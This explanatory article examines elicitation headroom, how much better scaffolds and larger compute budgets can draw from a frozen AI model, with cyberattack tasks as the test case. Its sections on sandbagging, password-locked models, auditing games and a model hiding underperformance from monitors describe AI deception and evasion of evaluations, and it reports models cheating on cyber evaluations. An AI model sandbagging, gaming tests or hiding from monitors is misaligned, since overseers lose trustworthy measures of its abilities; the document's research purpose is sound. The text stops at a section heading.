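# How much more could better scaffolding get out of an existing AI model? Estimating elicitation headroom, with cyber capability as the test case

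## What elicitation headroom is

Elicitation headroom is the gap between the best result anyone has measured so far from an existing AI model and the best result anyone could get from it with a stated amount of further work. The term applies mainly to large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text of their own, including computer code and commands. After a model has been trained, people keep finding better ways to use it, such as writing better instructions, connecting it to tools and letting it work for longer. Its scores on the same tests can then rise even though the model itself has not changed. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities have to allow for this, because someone else may later get better results from the same model.

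### Models, scaffolds and tests

Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the open release of AI models, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. A model is frozen when its weights no longer change. For example, a copy downloaded in January and still run in December with the same weights is frozen, even if the software around it has improved.

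That surrounding software is called the scaffold, or harness. A bare model takes in text and produces text. A scaffold runs a loop that turns the model into an agent, which can act over many steps. In each round, the scaffold gives the model the task and a record of events so far, runs the command the model writes, and adds the output to the record. In an early study, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, built four scaffolds on this pattern. The simplest had a short prompt and two tools, one for system commands and one for Python code. The most elaborate added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight possible actions at every step, and a second model chose among them.

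Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. For example, a tester might see an agent forget which files it has read and give it a notepad. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other techniques, such as writing prompts that break a task into parts, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. All of this takes effort, whether in engineering hours, repeated attempts or computing. One part that is easy to count is the token budget, the cap on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In its 2024 study, METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, which it intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

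Testers seldom measure a dangerous ability directly. They use proxy tasks to judge how close a system is to a threshold of severe harm, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes. For cyberattack, a common proxy is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string. The tester might put a line of random characters in a protected file on a practice website, where an agent can read it only by breaking in. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing multi-step attacks. An agent might start on an ordinary employee's machine in a mock company and have to reach a database several machines away.

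Time horizon is a more general yardstick. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR (2026) computes the horizon for any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For p = 80% the bracket equals 1/4. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of 30 minutes at 80%. If β is 0.5, the figure drops to seven and a half minutes. The human times behind such figures are often estimates: in the January update of its task set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

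### The definition

For one frozen model and one set of tasks, headroom is

H(e, t) = C(e, t) − C(measured)

Here C(measured) is the best score on record, and C(e, t) is the best score anyone reaches with effort e by date t. The score can be a success rate or a time horizon, but both terms must use the same measure and the same standard of reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a model's capability at a task as its probability of success within a computing budget, and separates tasks where that probability is practically zero from tasks where it exceeds a chosen floor. Anyone reporting a headroom figure should say whether it refers to a single success in a thousand tries or to a dependable skill.

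A headroom figure means nothing until e and t are stated. Suppose that testers measure a model at 40% on a set of cyber tasks, and that other people then try to do better. With invented numbers, the outcome might look like this:

| Effort (e) | Best score after six months | Best score after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer for a week, 1 million tokens per attempt | 44% (H = 4 points) | 52% (H = 12 points) |
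| Ten specialists for six months, 100 million tokens per attempt | 61% (H = 21 points) | 75% (H = 35 points) |

The headroom ranges from 4 to 35 points, even though the model and the tasks stay the same. The date matters even when the effort does not change, because an engineer can get more out of the model in a week once other people have published their methods. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

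Stating e also makes the question answerable. In an example from Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a test team of 100 full-time contractors could reasonably stand in for the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, because the team is larger and probably more skilled, but no team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community over several years. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift among AI developers, from asking what a model can do to asking what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time.

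If e means "up to this much effort" and methods stay available once found, C(e, t) never falls as e or t grows. H can be negative, since a hobbyist may get less out of a model than a well-funded laboratory already has. A test with a maximum score limits how much headroom we can measure, since a model at 97% can gain at most three points, however much it might improve on harder tasks. When t is in the past, published results give only a lower bound on C(e, t), because someone may have done better without publishing.

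METR's 2024 study compared scaffolds on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a model now long out of date. On 195 tasks, the simplest scaffold scored 30% (plus or minus 6) and the most elaborate scored 38% (plus or minus 6). One team's modest further work, up to March 2024, had gained eight points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The agents' performance had stopped rising by 500,000 tokens, but METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain", partly because it had not tried many obvious techniques. Only two of the 195 tasks concerned cybersecurity, so the eight points are very weak evidence about that field.

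The size of the headroom would matter a great deal to any agreement to halt the training of stronger models once AI reaches some level of skill at cyberattack, because new scaffolds could still push existing models past that level. Goemans and colleagues call improvements that do not come from the underlying model "non-model gains". They note that scaffolding often costs little compared with training a large model, and that scaffolding methods spread freely once known. *Safety Cases* (2024) had already argued that developers can hardly rule out later scaffolding advances that make a system dangerous, and must therefore show a large margin of safety. The main objection is that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, but answer that more people can reach dangerous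 results as accessible capability rises, even if the limit stays the same. Both positions can be true, and how safe a halt would be depends on how far today's measurements fall below that limit.

### Three senses of "frozen"

In the strict sense, a frozen model has fixed weights, and only its prompts, tools, surrounding software and computing time can change. Below, "frozen" has this meaning unless qualified.

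A looser sense of the term excludes large training runs but allows fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. A halt on large runs would still let anyone with a copy of the weights fine-tune the model, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

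People also call a model frozen when they can reach it only through a company's interface. Customers cannot change the weights, but the company can, and it may release a new version under an old product name, so a test report needs to identify the exact saved version of the weights. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends reporting both that version and how the testers ran the model, since sampling and reasoning budgets can change performance even with the same weights. An interface also limits what testers can try. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which supported a single kind of training, and it thought that full access to the weights might have given substantially stronger results.

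Some parts of an agent can fit the strict sense of headroom while others do not. In METR's most elaborate scaffold, a model with fixed weights proposed actions, and a copy fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. Under the strict sense, whatever part of the eight-point gain came from the fine-tuned copy does not count as headroom.

### What headroom is easily confused with

Elicitation headroom is most often confused with progress from newer models. The record score on a cyber benchmark may climb for a year because companies released better models, because people built better scaffolds, or both, and the scores alone don't show which. A headroom estimate therefore has to hold the model version constant. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its comparison because it probably used a different base model, so a difference in score could have come from the base model rather than from later improvements.

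Safeguards produce another kind of gap. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that this training often suppresses a capability without removing it, so a benchmark shows it as missing. If a model refuses a third of a tester's cyber tasks, its score will jump once someone gets round the refusals, even though it is no better at attacking anything. Testers can avoid the problem with a "helpful-only" version, trained by the developer to comply with every request. Because that version has different weights from the public model, both terms of the formula must come from it. Subtracting the public model's score from the helpful-only model's best result would mix headroom with the effect of the safeguards.

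A model might also hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Elicitation Game* imitates this with models trained to reveal certain abilities only when given a password. Redwood Research distinguishes between using elicitation to bound what human users could get out of a model and using it to bound what the model might do in deployment after holding back in tests. Headroom concerns what users could get out of a model, and it exists because nobody has yet put in enough skill, time or computing power.

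Finally, fine-tuning can add abilities that scaffolding had not drawn out. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that improves itself by editing its harness and updating its weights, which makes the two easier to compare. On a task of writing fast code for a particular chip, the weight updates led to design patterns that the original model never produced, however good the scaffold. On a data-cleaning task, the first updated version began rounding estimated counts to whole, non-negative numbers, a step that the harness edits had never introduced. The rounding is weaker evidence than the chip code, because a person who knew the subject could have added that instruction to a prompt in one line. This particular harness search missed it, which leaves open what the frozen model could have done with better help.

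### When the scaffold supplies the key step

The definition is hardest to apply when a scaffold contains the crucial part of the answer. *Foundational Challenges* gives the example of a model that can add, and whose prompt fully explains, with demonstrations, how to multiply using addition. The model can now multiply, though its weights have not changed. Either the prompt revealed an existing ability or the model learned a new one from it. The paper does not settle which, but warns that testers may overestimate a model if they credit it with something the prompt taught it.

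The multiplication prompt counts toward headroom because it works on numbers its writer never saw, anyone can copy it, and a person with the frozen model can now use it to get multiplication out of the model. But the formula, taken literally, would also count a scaffold that contains the hidden strings of a CTF benchmark, which would score 100% with any model or with none. C(e, t) therefore needs the condition that a scaffold's builders may not use the answers to the test tasks, and that the score must come from tasks that played no part in building the scaffold. METR applied this rule in 2024 and dropped some tasks because its developers had already worked with them.

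Many real cases fall in between. Suppose that an expert tells an agent which program on a network contains the flaw, and the agent does the rest. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, offers a way to measure help of this kind. It compares two probabilities of success on a step:

natural capability = P(success, with nothing supplied)

intrinsic capability = P(success, with correct results of the earlier steps supplied)

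If an agent exploits the flaw in 10% of attempts unaided and in 70% when told which program is faulty, the 60-point difference shows how much depends on finding the program. That difference counts as headroom only to the extent that the scaffold can find the program without the hint. In *STaD* (2026), which uses scaffolded questions to locate gaps in models' skills, the gains came from giving the model intermediate answers, not from restructuring the task. Its questions involved things like calendars and units rather than network attacks, but in any domain one can remove the supplied answers, keep the structure, and measure how much of the gain remains.

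How to count help depends on where it comes from. A flaw-finding tool that anyone can download is part of the scaffold. An expert's hints count as effort, so the expert's hours belong in e. A government's secret list of software flaws is different because the resulting score holds only for those who have the list. Goemans and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, "asset gain".

Dividing the credit between the model and its tools is a separate problem. *Foundational Challenges* mentions the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a team with its average contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. Suppose a model alone solves 10% of tasks, a tool alone solves none, and together they solve 50%. The model adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 30 points and the tool's is 20. The paper treats the choice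 of a suitable rule for AI systems, whether this one or another, as an open problem. For a decision about a halt, it may be more useful to run a cruder experiment and put a much weaker model into the same scaffold. If the score hardly changes, the tool is dangerous with or without the frozen model, but if it falls sharply, the result depends on the stronger model's weights.

Whether a scaffold reveals an ability or adds one matters for forecasts, though it doesn't change a score that someone has already reached. The weights contain a fixed set of abilities, so elicitation can gain nothing more from them once all have been revealed. People can keep adding abilities through scaffolds as they learn more about the task, as long as the model can follow what they write.

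## Can failed attempts ever show that a model cannot do something?

A model that breaks into a practice server during a test has shown that it can, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester has not found a way to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way of telling whether a tester has got the most out of a model. Developers still rely on failures as evidence. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often assume that a model that does not show a dangerous ability in testing probably cannot use it to do harm.

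### How much a failure is worth

A failed attempt is evidence only to the extent that the same attempt would have succeeded on a model that had the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability q1 if the model is dangerous and with probability q0 if it is not. After n independent failures, a tester should multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

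L = ((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n

For an ability that a model either has or lacks, q0 is zero. If a model with the ability has a 10% chance of showing it on each attempt, q1 is 0.1, and 20 failures give L = 0.9^20, or about 0.12. A tester who started at even odds should then put the chance that the model has the ability at about 11%. But if the scaffold lacks a tool the model needs, q1 is also zero, so L stays at 1 and the tester's estimate should not change, however many attempts fail.

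Testers usually don't know which of these situations they are in, and their attempts are not independent, because all of them use the same scaffold. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the scaffold lacks something essential. Twenty failures then give L = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 0.38, and more attempts with that scaffold cannot push L below 0.3. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model has the ability never drops below 23% unless the testers try a different scaffold.

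Kaur likewise finds that the quality of a procedure matters more than the number of trials. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failure of that procedure is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed list of prompts on which a dangerous model misbehaves once in a thousand times and a safe one once in two thousand. Kaur also agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that failures, however many, barely change the odds that some method exists that could draw out a rare ability.

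### The argument from failure

People who make decisions about AI models usually need to know something narrower, which is whether later users will succeed where the testers failed. To get from "our testers failed" to "later users will fail", we need four premises:

1. The testers put in at least as much effort as any later user will.
2. The test tasks represent the harmful ones.
3. Nobody will find a new technique that changes the result.
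4. The model was trying.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four premises can be only about 66% sure that all four are true if the premises are independent (0.9^4), and at least 60% sure however they are related. These figures are minimums for confidence in the conclusion, because the model could lack the ability even if a premise is false.

### Did the testers try hard enough?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind researchers write that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". A cautious developer could put in more effort than an attacker would, in both hours and quality of work. The researchers think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and they leave open how much elicitation is right.

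Barnett and Thiergart set a higher standard, arguing that tests for misuse work only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not states, which have large resources and specialist staff. The abilities of the most capable states are also classified, so outside testers can't know how good they need to be. Such a state might not bother with a model that is no better than its own experts, unless the model lets it automate attacks on a large scale.

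In the Redwood Research essay on when elicitation bounds risk, Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get out of a model, and generalization-bounding elicitation puts one on how dangerously the model itself might behave in deployment. In both, the developer replaces an adversary it cannot test with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. For human attackers, the stand-in is a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker.

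When a red team stands in for attackers, the developer only has to compare the two groups' labour and skill, as in the earlier example of 100 contractors and lone-wolf terrorists, rather than find the model's limit. The comparison also still holds after some progress in methods, because the red team can read whatever the attackers read. Testers may have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without refusals or the right to fine-tune it. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers lose those advantages if attackers steal the weights or the developer publishes them.

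The disagreement is only partial. Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse, testers need to consider only what humans can elicit, and that such tests could work in principle. They doubt that present testers meet the conditions. Some companies' policies do at least compare testers with attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of those policies, quotes one that ties the resources spent on elicitation to the resources of the attackers in each threat scenario. The review scores this provision at 75% and recommends more detail on what resources the company assumes attackers have. Without that detail, an outsider cannot check whether the red team was strong enough.

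### Do the tests resemble the harm?

Proxy tasks can be far from the harm they stand in for. The Google DeepMind researchers give the example of an amateur who builds a bioweapon with a model's help. Nobody can ethically test that, but testers can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about the process. The researchers add that the danger threshold may also be vague, since someone has to decide what counts as meaningful help.

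Cyber testers are better placed because they can use a cyber range. Even so, a score only predicts results on more tasks of the same kind. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions should do about as well on other questions from that set, but that real targets do not come from such a set. An attacker may also take a route that the testers never considered.

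Testers can use a task that is easier than causing the harm itself. Clymer's account allows for this, since a proxy task may consist of easier components of the dangerous one. If every route to some harm requires a step that the model cannot do, showing that it fails at that step is enough. This evidence is weaker when the model only just fails. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system that barely fails at every component might still reach the required level through in-context learning, that is, by picking up a skill from the material in its prompt while it works. The argument also depends on the testers being right that no other route exists. Failure by a wide margin at an unavoidable step is therefore much better evidence than a low average score on a mixed set of puzzles.

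### Will someone find a better technique?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company released in September, describes its own test results as a lower bound. It lists further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds as ways others could get more out of the model. Later scaffolds have already shown earlier cyber scores to be large underestimates.

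A red team can stand in for adversaries as new techniques appear only if the set of adversaries stays fixed. If the concern is five known criminal groups, a red team can match their numbers, adopt each published method when they do, and rerun the tests. It cannot stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. Suppose 1,000 research groups each have a 1 in 500 chance of finding a scaffold that takes a frozen model past a danger threshold. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. A red team as productive as ten of those groups would succeed only 2% of the time, so its failure would be almost no evidence of what the community will find.

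The comparison gets worse over time because even a skilled red team cannot use methods that haven't been invented yet. Because published methods spread, the best attempt in the world matters more than the typical one. Clymer suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. That works while the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can restrict it after a bad result. If people have already downloaded the weights, a new test can reveal the danger, but nobody can recall the copies.

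Another reply is that some models are too weak for any scaffold to make them dangerous. *Safety Cases* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Few people would demand a search through all possible scaffolds before accepting that GPT-2 can't take over a well-defended network. This reply depends on the model being far below the threshold for dangerous capability, so it becomes less convincing as models approach it. GPT-6 Astra has already reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI defines that level partly by the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

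### Was the model trying?

Clymer mentions two reasons a model may do worse than it could, a lasting aversion to harmful tasks and a habit of imitating what a human would do even when the model has a better strategy. Sandbagging is harder to remove than either. An aversion to harm will probably show up across many tasks, so a developer can remove it by including some dangerous tasks in the training of a "helpful-only" model. A model that sandbags might do so only on the few tests that matter most, in which case general training would not affect the behaviour.

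Sandbagging is also hard to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, it is a shortfall relative to the model's true capability, which testers may not know. Researchers therefore build models whose hidden ability they do know. They train a model to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Other researchers then try to recover the ability without the password. The share they recover estimates q1 in Kaur's formula, which is how often their methods would succeed on a model that was hiding something.

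*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, using models that are now old and small. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, recovered most of the coding ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model at first produced too few correct answers to learn from.

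*The Elicitation Game* compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, two methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. Activation steering alters the numbers that pass through a model while it runs. The study also introduced a kind of locked model that is harder to unlock, made with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the internal patterns behind a chosen ability. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of locked model, while steering failed on both. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the study recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

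In these experiments, the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could identify sandbagging models without knowing in advance which they were. One team prepared two password-locked models and three harmless ones, and gave some of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging, using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly. The one model it confidently judged fit for deployment was a sandbagger. It also suspected all three harmless models, including a copy of its own weak reference model with extra layers that did nothing. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five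 correctly.

One of the locked models underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks. Its password was a change in how the prompt indented the tool descriptions. Ordinary prompting raised its score by 8 percentage points, and the password raised it by 13. After the game, the researchers trained it on a single correct demonstration, which raised its score by about 35 points. So training revealed the underperformance but overstated its size by more than 20 points. Training sometimes improved harmless models too, one by 10 points on a set of science questions. A large gain after training is therefore a warning sign of sandbagging, but it doesn't prove that a model is sandbagging or measure by how much.

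One demonstration fully restored both locked models on the tasks where they had underperformed. But Taylor and colleagues caution that models that sandbag for their own reasons may be harder to unlock than models trained to respond to a password. Supervised examples also seem more dependable than reinforcement learning. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to underperform could resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on ordinary examples quickly recovered the skill.

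Supervised fine-tuning needs someone who can produce the examples, and Barnett and Thiergart think it will fail when nobody can. People can demonstrate how to exploit a known type of software flaw, but not a type that only the model would find. Clymer replies that a person can spend a week on an example that an agent would produce in five minutes, so the problem may become serious only once models are far better than people. The extra time helps less with attacks nobody has thought of.

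In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could sandbag (deliberately underperform) when instructed to, and could largely hide this from monitors when told to do that too. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because the model was following instructions, these tests are not evidence that it held back in OpenAI's other tests.

How much this matters for headroom depends on which of Clymer's two jobs the tester is doing. If no prompt or scaffold can reach a hidden skill without the password, people who have only the frozen model can't use that skill, so it adds no headroom for them. The skill could still affect how the model behaves in deployment, where something in the input might act as the password. Fine-tuning is a useful way to check for such skills, but the resulting score doesn't apply to the frozen model.

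### What a tester can claim

The safest claim is an observed lower bound, such as "this model solved 12 of these 40 tasks in this scaffold". It doesn't depend on any of the four premises, and later attempts can raise the figure but not lower it.

A conditional upper bound specifies who is trying, how hard and until when. For example, a tester might claim that no group of five people with $50,000 will get a certain frozen model past 60% on a set of tasks before next June, provided that the weights stay secure and the model was not sandbagging. In the notation used earlier, C(e, t) is at most 60% for that effort and date. A strong red team's failure can support such a claim. The claim covers only the people it describes, so it could still be true even if someone else did better. It no longer applies if a condition fails, for instance if someone steals the weights.

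Failed attempts should not be the only support for a conditional upper bound. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a Google DeepMind argument that a model could not secretly work against its developers, because the argument relies almost entirely on behavioural tests and gives no reason why tests alone are enough. Traditional safety engineering would add formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. For a cyber claim, fine-tuning checks could add support, as could an analysis showing that every route to the harm includes a step at which the model fails badly.

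A forecast covers anyone who might try, and gives a probability instead of a ceiling. A forecaster might estimate a 20% chance that someone gets the same model past 60% before 2029. The red team's failure is only a small part of the evidence for that estimate. The forecaster also needs to know how much people have improved other frozen models over similar periods, how many people are working on the problem, and how far the model started from the threshold. If a halt on training began after a strong model's weights were already public, governments could no longer limit who tries, so they would have to rely on such a forecast.

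## How success rises with computing time

The easiest kind of effort to add is computing time. Someone who has a frozen model and a working scaffold needs only money, not new ideas, to let the agent run ten times longer. Testers measure the effect with an inference scaling curve, which plots success rate against the computing a model uses while it works on a task. (Inference means running a trained model.)

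### How testers draw the curve

A tester doesn't have to repeat the whole test at every budget. It is enough to run each task several times under one large token cap and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), define the curve for a single run i as

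S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

where s_i is the run's final score and κ_i is the token count at which the run first reached it. For a task that a model either solves or doesn't, s_i is 1 or 0. The curve for a whole benchmark is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ S_i(t)

Suppose a model attempts a task four times, each capped at 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 0.4 million, 2 million and 7 million tokens, and fails once. The curve is then at 25% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% for 5 million and 75% for 10 million. Testers usually plot tokens on a logarithmic scale, so equal distances represent equal multiples of the budget.

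A curve made this way can never fall, because a run keeps its credit once it has succeeded. That suits a CTF, where finding the string completes the task, but is less suitable for open questions, where a model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in each run, scores dropped on most of their benchmarks.

The method also assumes that cutting a long run off at 1 million tokens gives the same result as allowing only 1 million from the start. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents' abilities, METR points out that this holds only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. People plan differently when they have a week to finish a job than when they have a day. METR thinks testers should ideally tell agents their budget and how they will be scored, though nobody knows how large the effect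 is.

Success can also be plotted against money spent. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench, a public set of CTFs, with a spending cap that the agents didn't know about. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4% of the challenges with a cap of $2.10 per attempt, and 76.1% when the same runs were replayed with a cap of $0.80. The larger budget added about ten points without any change to the model or scaffold. GPT-5.5 had less to gain because most of its successful attempts cost less than $0.80. Claude Fable 5 scored zero at every budget because it refused every task before using any tools, so its results are not evidence about its ability.

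### Deciding whether a curve has flattened

If a curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound on what the same set-up would achieve with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log10(2)

g is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log10(2) is about 0.3, a gain of 3 points over the last doubling gives a g of about 10. The researchers count a curve as having plateaued if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

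A curve can fail this test with very little growth. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, as in the CTF data described below, one success adds 0.28 percentage points. If a single run first succeeds in the upper half of the budget, g stays just below 1, but a second such success raises it to almost 2. Two late successes in 355 runs can therefore be enough to label a curve "still rising", so the label alone is weak evidence of a large remaining gain.

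A plateau needs similar caution, because the slope describes only the last stretch measured and the test setup may have caused the flattening. A step limit, a timeout or poor handling of the agent's memory can stop progress before the tokens run out.

### Larger budgets for cyber tasks

Testers used to have some reason to keep token budgets small. Like the GPT-4 agents in METR's 2024 study, many earlier models soon stopped improving as the budget grew. They lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost of testing.

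In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that this had changed in models released from November 2025. Each organisation tested older and newer models on some of its private cyber tasks with unusually generous limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns (rounds of the scaffold's loop) at Irregular. Both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. At AISI, about 8% of the tasks were not solved in any attempt within 10 million tokens but were solved in at least one within 50 million.

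Each doubling of the budget raised AISI's success rate by roughly the same number of points. In symbols,

S(t) ≈ a + b × log2(t)

where b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points for each. At 5 points per doubling, going from 40% to 50% takes four times as many tokens, and going from 40% to 60% takes sixteen times as many. The pattern has to end at some point, since no success rate can exceed 100%. AISI also saw gains of this shape on its cyber ranges, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens.

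Single attempts were still cheap. An AISI run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and about $20 on most hard ones, with a few averaging close to $100. Testing gets expensive because it takes many tasks and several runs of each. At $10 a run, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $10,000 for one model in one scaffold. An attacker with a single target wouldn't need all those runs, so a tester on a tight budget could easily give each attempt fewer tokens than the attacker would.

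AISI and Irregular note that they tested only cyber tasks and had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. They also couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although the difference between models in the same type of scaffold suggests that the model matters. AISI later reported, in July 2026, that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may not reflect the skill that the task was meant to test.

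### Why some benchmarks respond more than others

McFadyen and colleagues compared curves across subjects. In their main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 attempted five benchmarks in one simple scaffold. The benchmarks were TerminalBench (jobs done by typing commands), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The researchers added existing AISI data from ten models on a set of CTFs and from five models on a cyber range called The Last Ones. All these models predate GPT-6 Astra.

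| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly newer ones |
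| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | Some |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 | – | 50 million | – | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100 million | – | – | Three of five |

The gain per tenfold increase is the average gain divided by log10(cap/usual budget), which makes the rows easier to compare. TerminalBench scores rose only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by little more than a third, so the gain was large relative to the extra tokens. HealthBench scores hardly changed with over 600 times the usual budget. These figures are rough; FrontierMath, for example, had only 12 tasks, and its gain varied across models by about as much as the average gain itself.

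The researchers used context compaction to make such long runs possible. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written. The agent could then continue, but it risked losing a detail it would need later. The budgets look enormous partly because the model rereads the record at every step. With a record of 100,000 tokens, 500 steps use 50 million tokens.

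The researchers also let models submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the scaffold told the model whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Extra answers raised scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It gave a smaller but statistically significant benefit on SWE-Bench Pro and no clear benefit on the other three.

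To prevent endless loops, a second model ended a run once it judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. At least 99.5% of HealthBench runs ended this way. The HealthBench curve is flat because models ran out of different answers before they had used 10 million tokens. Trying again raised scores by 14 points, but 90% of that gain came within the first three answers. A different scaffold might have kept the search going, and McFadyen and colleagues say that their results don't rule this out. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, explains the differences between benchmarks by whether agents can check their own work. An agent can run a program or test an attack and see what happens, but it gets no such signal about medical advice.

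All the cyber runs included feedback on correctness, so nobody can tell from them how much the feedback helped. It probably matters less for a CTF than for an exam question, because an agent can't find a long random string by repeated guessing. An attacker on a real network also often sees whether a step has worked. The feedback would be less realistic for tasks where success is hard to recognise, such as deciding whether stolen data is genuine.

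#### One long attempt or several short ones

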